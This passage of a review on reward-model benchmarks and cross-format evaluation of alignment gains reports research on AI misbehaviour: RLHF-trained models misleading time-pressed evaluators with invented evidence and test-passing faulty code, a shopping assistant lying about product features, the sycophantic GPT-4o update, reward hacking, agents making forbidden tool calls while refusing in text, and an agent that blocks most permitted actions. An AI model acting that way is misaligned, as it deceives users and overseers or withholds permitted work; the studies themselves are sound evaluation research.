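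The accuracy test in that study used prompts and answers from RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. It was the first widely used benchmark of its kind, and top reward models soon scored above 90% on it. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has one correct answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. A separate set of its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. On these, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it earns more credit if its scores for the correct answers are close together.

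Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, having each choose among 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is strong evidence for best-of-n use, with two limitations. Most of the seven benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the correlation may be lower for open-ended writing. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

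LLM judges can take the same test either by choosing the best of four answers or by rating each answer separately. Malik and colleagues report whichever score is higher. Judges often gave answers tied ratings and lost credit for it. A developer who plans to use a judge for ratings should not rely on its leaderboard score, because the judge may have earned that score by choosing among answers.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair test and a best-of-n test built from the same answers. The labels come from GPT-4's ratings of single answers, so even the pair test is not based on direct comparisons. In the best-of-n test, a reward model passes an item only if it prefers the winner to every loser. The two tests can rank LLM judges differently. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Mistral Large on pairs by 76.4% to 72.5% but lost on best-of-n by 51.8% to 58.3%.

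The researchers found that the best-of-n test generally predicted actual best-of-5 results better than the pair test did. Their leaderboard suggests the advantage is small for ordinary reward models. The two tests rank the leaderboard's eight reward models that output a score in almost the same order, with one swap between neighbours on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. If the researchers used these eight to check the predictions, any difference in correlation comes from very few changes in rank.

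*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reported a larger conflict when it tested several reward models for questions about images. The model that chose best among 16 answers did worst on two newer reward-model benchmarks. Another model learned to prefer human-written captions to a model's own captions. It scored 36% on a benchmark of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, and in best-of-16 selection it picked captions with more invented details than a random choice did. In this case, both tests exposed the same fault, which was that the reward model had learned to recognise human writing.

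### Why training results are harder to predict

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using 17 of their reward models and starting from the same Tulu model. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Some of the results:

| Reward model's starting point and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
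| Tulu 3 8B RL, Skywork and Tulu data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selecting responses in best-of-16 sampling, but it barely improved the policy when used for PPO. Excluding three of the 17 reward models that were deliberately poor, the published scores give a correlation with RewardBench 2 of 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. It reflects the inclusion of five reward models that had high benchmark scores but weak PPO results, and that came from a different model family than the policy or had seen different training prompts.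 The other nine all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Four other reward-model tests gave similar results.

In the best-of-16 test, the Llama-based reward models were better than any of the others at choosing among answers from the policy that PPO started from. Bad ranking at the start of training therefore can't explain their failure.

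A possible reason, given by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that training depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both pick the same answer in best-of-3 selection. But PPO is a policy-gradient method, and the basic form of these methods raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above average. The best answer is 0.01 above average for the first reward model and 0.5 for the second, so the first gives a push toward that answer that is 50 times weaker.

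Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example. It would not fix a reward model that separates answers widely in general but hardly distinguishes the ones this particular policy tends to write. Razin and colleagues therefore look at reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

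(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. Since the variance depends on the policy, the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for training another.

In their main experiment, an existing reward model called ArmoRM supplied the true reward for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. For a sixth, they squeezed ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. They put all the scores on a common scale before training. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated with these properties as follows:

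| Property of the reward model | Correlation with increase in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance on the policy's answers | 0.83 |
| Pair accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Pair accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. The experiment used only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to make this point, so we should not expect the negative correlations elsewhere. High variance is also not enough by itself. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. With longer training, a less accurate reward model can also stop improving the policy sooner or start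 making it worse.

These results limit the argument in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The argument is correct for best-of-n, because stretching or squeezing the scores never changes which answer comes first. But the distances between scores also matter for reinforcement learning with a limited budget.

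It is still unclear what went wrong with the Llama-based reward models. They may have had low variance on the Tulu policy's answers, or the policy may have moved during training to answers they overrated. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the problem seems to have been overrating. Three kinds of reward model gave similar results in best-of-n, but PPO policies trained with two of them quickly got worse, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. A best-of-n test could not have revealed this if the policy only began writing the overrated answers during training.

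Some newer benchmarks are checked against both uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with their rankings by best-of-n results and by PPO results. It uses a single policy with 0.5 billion parameters. This keeps differences between policies from affecting the comparison, but the theory of Razin and colleagues gives a reason to expect a different ranking with another policy.

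### When human votes are the outcome

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained using different reward models. Nine reward models scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three models without this training.

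Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes 16,038 earlier votes from the same website. A reward model's accuracy on these votes predicted the policies' results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Its ability to rank 20 well-known language models correctly barely predicted them, so a reward model that ranks whole systems well may still choose poorly between single answers. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy, with correlations up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

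RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists RewardBench scores of 93.8 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 92.0 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, two of the nine reward models. The policies trained with them reached Arena scores of 1173 and 1172, no better than the untrained model's 1178. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216.

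The 0.77 correlation is uncertain because it rests on only nine reward models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. It also came from the best of many measures that the researchers compared. The formats matched too, since comparisons from one website were used to predict comparisons from the same website. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, their correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable questions did not. The votes therefore probably predicted the scores partly because both reflected the same taste in style.

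### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A reward model trained on ratings may differ from one trained on comparisons because the two were trained on different answers, rather than because of the format. HelpSteer2-Preference removes this problem by collecting both kinds of feedback on the same answers. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, and then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call them equal. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely and pairs whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

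The averaged comparisons correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, so the formats agreed far better than in the data of Bansal and colleagues. But the comparisons still favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of feedback. For comparisons they tried the usual Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They also tried two variants that use the strength of the preference, m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

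margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

If Δ is 0.8 and the chosen answer is much better, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.37, the margin loss 2.31 and the scaled loss 1.11. The margin loss demands a wider gap for a stronger preference, while the scaled loss simply counts the pair three times. On RewardBench, the reward models scored as follows:

| Training feedback | RewardBench (%) |
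|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1. The loss mattered nearly as much as the format, and training on both formats gave the best result. RewardBench uses pairwise comparisons, so if matching the training format to the test helped, the comparison-trained reward models should have scored higher, but the rating-trained one did at least as well.

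This is good evidence that the format need not matter much to pair accuracy when the answers are the same and the labels are reliable. It does not contradict the crossed experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because these annotators saw both answers while rating them, and such ratings may well reflect the same qualities as comparisons. The test also covers reward models, not the policies trained with them. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that ratings converted into pairs trained weaker Bradley–Terry models than real comparisons did, which suggests that the comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked.

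### Keeping ties and degrees of preference

The scaled loss uses the strength of a preference but can't use ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose a loss that can use both. They turn each label into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and minimise

loss = −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ)

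where Δ is now the first answer's score minus the second's. The loss is smallest when Δ = log[z/(1 − z)]. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together, and "slightly better" pulls them towards a gap of 1.10. With only "better" and "worse" to choose from, an annotator who sees no difference has to pick one at random, which adds noise. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels made reward models more accurate, including on unfamiliar data, and adding some tied pairs helped as well.

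The theory assumes that z matches, on average, the share of people who would prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. If annotators use the phrase when only 60% would agree, the correct reward gap is 0.41, but the reward model learns a gap more than twice as large.

Discarding weak preferences is common. The Llama 3 team collected preferences at four levels of strength, merged the top two levels and dropped the rest. This leaves a reward model with few examples of answers that are close in quality, which it has to tell apart in best-of-n selection.

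### Choosing pairs from a larger pool

Developers can also obtain comparisons by generating N answers, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others, as Frick and colleagues did for DPO. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs. Let F be the share of the policy's answers that are no better than a given answer. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the policy, and no single answer is very likely, their result simplifies to

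learned score ≈ (N − 1) log F + constant

The reward model ranks answers correctly for any N, but the gaps between their scores grow with N. If one answer is at the 99th percentile of quality and another is at the 95th, their scores differ by 0.04 with N = 2, so the reward model gives the better answer a 51% chance of winning. With N = 16, the scores differ by 0.62 and the chance is 65%. A larger pool makes differences near the top easier to learn, which should help with best-of-n selection. In practice, the rejected answer comes from the same pool as the winner, so the formula is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate as N grows.

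The drawback is that nearly every pair then contains an excellent answer, leaving the reward model with few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers takes most of the resources. They also suggest adjusting the mix of generated answers so that many fall between the ones the reward model must later distinguish.

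### Matching the benchmark to the use

For each use, a different score is the best starting point:

| Use of the reward model | Benchmark score to start with | Test to run before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Accuracy with one correct answer among several, in the relevant domain | Selection from the intended policy's own answers, with the planned n |
| PPO or GRPO | The same score, but only to rule out weak candidates | Short training runs from the intended policy with several reward models |
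| Choosing pairs for DPO | Accuracy on human comparisons | A trial DPO run, with the policy judged by ratings or checkable questions as well as comparisons |

The evidence is strongest for best-of-n, where testing takes little compute because every reward model can score the same stored answers. For reinforcement learning, benchmark scores are little help in choosing between decent reward models. Developers will probably do better to start with a reward model built on a model from the policy's family and check how widely its scores vary across the policy's answers to each prompt. Malik and colleagues advise developers who prefer the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model from another family to apply that recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model.

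The choice of benchmark also affects which evaluation formats remain held out. If a developer trains several reward models on ratings and keeps the one that best predicts human comparisons, comparisons are no longer a held-out format for a policy trained with that reward model.

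## Checking published gains against a second kind of evaluation

Most people who read a reported win rate can't train a second policy or rerun the judge, but they can often find another evaluation of the same model, such as a rating benchmark, a test with an answer key or a public vote. The second evaluation rarely differs only in format. It usually uses new prompts, and sometimes a new judge or information that the first judge lacked. A reader should list everything that changed before attributing a smaller gain to the format.

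### Large gains by comparison, small gains by rating

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, reported two comparison benchmarks and one rating benchmark for every policy in their main experiments. SimPO is a relative of DPO that also learns directly from chosen and rejected answers. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β(a_chosen − a_rejected) − γ)

where a is the average log-probability the policy gives to each token of an answer, β sets the scale, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer has to win. Averaging over tokens weakens the incentive to write long answers.

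One published gain for SimPO looks clearly inflated. SimPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 25.3% to 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 22.3% to 33.8% on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, where the judge rates single answers from 1 to 10, the average went from 6.9 to 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and from 8.1 to 8.0 with GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo judged all three benchmarks, so a change of judge can't explain the contrast. However, the benchmarks use different prompts and different numbers of them (805 for AlpacaEval 2, 500 for Arena-Hard and 80 for MT-Bench).

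The other three models in the main experiments help to interpret this. Two of them had only learned to imitate chat answers before SimPO training ("lightly tuned" below), while the Instruct models were finished products. A gain of 15 points means more for a model that starts at 5% than for one that starts at 25%, so the table also converts each win rate p to a Bradley–Terry strength, log[p/(1 − p)], and gives the increase:

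| Model before SimPO | AlpacaEval 2 gain, points | As strength | Arena-Hard gain, points | As strength | MT-Bench gain (GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, lightly tuned | 15.7 | 1.66 | 20.1 | 2.19 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B, lightly tuned | 14.6 | 1.38 | 15.3 | 2.72 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.1 | 1.13 | 8.4 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.2 | 0.70 | 11.5 | 0.58 | 0.1 |

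When measured in points, the AlpacaEval gains are all about the same size, and half of them don't seem to show up in the ratings. The gains get smaller from the top row to the bottom when they are expressed as strengths, and so do the ratings.

For the lightly tuned models, each unit of AlpacaEval strength came with about 0.86 rating points. At that rate, the Instruct models should have gained roughly 1.0 and 0.6 points, but they gained 0.4 and 0.1. If ratings vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages over 80 questions has a standard error of up to 0.3, so both shortfalls are around two standard errors. Using Arena-Hard instead of AlpacaEval lowers the expected gains to about 0.3 points for each model, and the shortfall mostly disappears. Both benchmarks use comparisons, so format can't explain this difference.

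Meng and colleagues blame MT-Bench, which they say separates methods poorly, probably because it has few questions and rates each answer on its own. Their later runs support this. They retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine methods, this time using a stronger model to rank the training answers. On average, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.6 points and the MT-Bench rating by 0.2. A difference of 0.2 can't be detected from a single pair of MT-Bench scores, but it is easier to detect across nine pairs.

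The ratings may also have stayed flat because the policy got worse at some tasks. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.7% to 50.7%. MT-Bench includes mathematics and reasoning questions, so losses there could have cancelled gains elsewhere. Coarse ratings, different prompts and a real loss of skill could together explain most of the SimPO contrast without any effect from the format.

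### What a length correction changes

AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a policy would have done if its answers had been as long as the opponent's. Only the calculation changes, while the judge, prompts, format and answers stay the same.

Correcting for answer length can remove a large part of a gain. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate by 14.1 points but nearly doubled the length of its answers, and the length-controlled gain was 6.7 points. SimPO's gain on the same model fell less, from 20.1 to 15.0 points. SimPO made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers slightly shorter, so the correction increased the gain from 15.2 to 18.7 points.

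This study did not correct Arena-Hard win rates for answer length, and CPO, whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, scored slightly higher there (22.6% against 21.0%). Average answer length is therefore the first thing to check when a paper reports raw win rates. A gain that remains after correcting for length still comes from comparing answers, so it may depend on tone or layout.

### Tests with an answer key

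A test with an answer key does not depend on a judge's opinion, but it also measures something different from a win rate. A policy's responses can become more pleasant and better organised without the policy learning any new facts, so an unchanged score on such a test is no evidence against a higher win rate. A lower score is more informative because it shows what the policy got worse at.

Meng and colleagues found an example after users complained about their released Llama model. They trained it again at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model:

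| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | School mathematics (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

These mathematics scores come from a different test setup than the GSM8K scores above. The first 18.6 points of win rate came with almost no loss, but the next 9.1 came with a drop of about 20 points in mathematics. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would choose the higher rate.

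This loss can be avoided. SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B-it's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its scores in mathematics (87.4% before, 88.0% after) and general knowledge (72.7% before, 72.2% after) barely changed. The model also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote by comparing responses. Because these votes are comparisons too, they confirm the gain with human judges and new prompts but don't test it in a different format.

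Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, made the same kind of check on a larger scale. They combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They then scored versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO. The three versions had learned to imitate different sets of chat answers first:

| Data used before DPO | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | World knowledge, change | Instruction following, change | Safety, change |
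|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

World knowledge scores fell every time, by a small amount that exceeds the margin of error. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from zero. The Magpie policy, which gained most on Arena-Hard, also became noticeably safer, so its higher win rate came with at least one improvement that can be checked against an answer key.

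Feuer and colleagues asked judges for separate verdicts on five criteria, along with an overall verdict, to find out what the Arena-Hard judge was rewarding. The correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Since the same judge gave all six verdicts, its overall preference may have influenced its verdict on style.

Their second test is harder to explain away. They altered the Magpie policy's answers and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The sarcastic versions were meant to be obnoxious, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for answers that are now wrong.

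Feuer and colleagues ran this test only with comparisons. A judge who rates single answers might overlook a wrong fact just as easily. The study is therefore good evidence that an Arena-Hard gain can be mostly style, but weak evidence that the comparison format is responsible. Testing the format's role would require ratings of the same altered answers, much like those Tripathi and colleagues collected for assertive rewrites.

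### Public votes and private variants

Chatbot Arena's visitors write their own prompts, which makes the vote hard to prepare for in principle. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that some companies can prepare anyway, because they receive many of the prompts. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same training budget and varied only the share of Arena data:

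| Share of Arena data (%) | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The paper's headline improvement of 112% is the 26.4-point rise divided by the starting score of 23.5%.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena. The prompts are the most likely reason, since Arena-Hard takes its questions from Chatbot Arena. All three runs trained the models to imitate answers, so there was no feedback format for the evaluation to match. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gain carries over, because chat answers can improve without any gain in knowledge. Comparisons on open-ended prompts from another source would have tested the claim more directly.

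LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. LMArena is right about this, although the paper's abstract does attribute the figure to Arena-Hard.

The two sides also disagree about private testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the highest score, some of that score is luck. Their paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50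 tests with 3,000 votes.

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The best of 50 equally good variants scores about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so a bias of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. That bias comes only from luck and fades as new votes arrive. The simulated variants also differed in true strength, and the gain from picking the strongest lasts. In a live test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

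LMArena thinks it is good that private testing helps companies find their best model. But if a company picks its release by Arena votes, a later Arena score is no longer held-out evidence of a gain, even if new votes remove all the luck from the score. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Another, simpler problem with the Llama 4 release was that Meta published a score for a version people could not download. Its announcement, as Willison quotes it, reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. When LMArena tested the release version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

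LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model for human preference, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of its contests. They show longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

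Only the model changed between the two versions' evaluations. The format, pool of voters and source of prompts stayed the same, so the drop to 32nd place is not evidence about how ratings and comparisons differ. It does show why readers should check that the exact model named in a benchmark table is the one on offer. It would have been useful to have people rate the experimental version's answers one at a time, to test whether they liked the emoticons only when they could also see a plainer answer.

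### Ratings before and after the outcome is known

Some gains disappear when the judges learn more, even if they use the same scale. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that can see every product's features while the customer can't. A larger Llama model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. One policy learned from choices made right after the conversation. The other learned from choices made after the simulated customer had found out whether the purchase met the stated need, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Both policies started from Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO.

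Two hundred people then used the assistants, half with each. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product:

| Policy learned from | First rating | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choices | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
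| Choices with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Utility is −1 for a product that lacks the feature and 0 for no purchase. For a product that has the feature, utility is the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. The policy trained on immediate choices left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a policy trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

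The same people gave both ratings on the same scale after the same conversation, so the only difference was what they knew. Both policies had trained on comparisons, which makes the first rating a held-out format, but their scores on it differed by only 0.05, far less than the standard error of about 0.14. On the second rating they differed by 1.06. Changing the format doesn't help judges who lack the relevant facts. This should hold wherever users can't check an answer at the time, although the setting here is artificial, with hidden features and ten scenarios.

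Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar failure with people who could have checked the answers but had little time. They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then judged answers one at a time, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and stated how confident they were that each answer was correct.

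| Training reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate before (%) | Error rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The share of correct answers hardly rose in any of the three. On questions that the second question-answering policy and its base model both got wrong, people accepted 65.1% of the trained policy's answers, compared with 41.0% of the base model's. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

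The first row is the most relevant to formats. Its reward model learned from comparisons by Arena visitors, while the evaluators were other people who judged single answers. The gain of 9.4 points held up when both the judges and the format changed, and only checking against the answer key showed that it was almost entirely false. Similarly, the policy of Liu and colleagues did well on Arena-Hard after it had largely stopped helping users. The time limits probably made the effect larger, since three minutes is very short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, but judges in ordinary evaluations are often in a hurry too.

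### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had measured before the release.

The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users usually see one answer, so a thumb is a rating with two levels. OpenAI's evaluations on fixed test sets looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users. The A/B test tracked thumbs, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how people used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update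 because users seemed to like it.

The thumbs ratings in the A/B test matched the new training signal in format and type of judge, so a good result there was weak evidence. The side-by-side preferences used a different format but came from the same users at the same moment, and people who enjoy agreement will probably enjoy it in either format. The experts differed from the users in what they looked for and how long they spent with the model. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the side-by-side preferences were less favourable than the thumbs ratings.

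OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case is therefore closer to the shopping assistant than to a difference between ratings and comparisons. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good.

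### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

A related effect appears when the task changes but the standard of judgement stays the same. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and usually test these refusals in chat. The same models increasingly work as agents that can call tools, for example to transfer money or change a student's grade.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests to five open-weight models, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Simple programs checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as a transfer without an approval number. The main measure is

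divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B both refused about three quarters of the requests in chat, so a chat evaluation would have rated them as equally safe. With tools, however, Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on 23%. Command R7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its low rate reflects infrequent tool use at least as much as an ability to recognise harmful requests.

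Safety reminders in the instructions reduced the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six of the larger, frontier models they tested sometimes attempted forbidden tool calls while refusing in text, even with safety reminders. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes agents that made prohibited calls while using the language of refusal.

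These studies compare finished models in chat and in tool use. They include no versions from before safety training, so they can't show how much of a safety gain carries over from chat to tools. The wording of Gupta and colleagues' requests also differed between the two settings, because the tool versions named specific tools. For a discussion of formats, the results are mainly a warning that a refusal rate measured in chat may not hold when the model uses tools.

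A safety score from tool use can mislead, since an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore tests agents on two kinds of task built from the same workflow: forbidden actions that look routine, and permitted actions that look risky. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones.

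## A procedure for cross-format evaluation

Unlike readers of published results, who are limited to existing evaluations, a team testing its own policy can change the format, the judge and the standard of success one at a time.

### What published guidance covers

NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document tells evaluators to check LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and keep the data used to adjust an evaluation separate from the data behind the final results. It builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It mainly covers capability tests, so it needs some extension to apply to alignment gains.

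*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) lists 45 questions that users of LLM judges should answer. The questions cover the judge's version, its full instructions, whether it rates or compares responses, and how its output becomes a score. None covers the kind of feedback used to train the model under evaluation, so a team could answer all 45 and still report only an evaluation whose format matches that feedback.

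*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for standard errors and sample sizes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the evaluation shows no difference where none exists.

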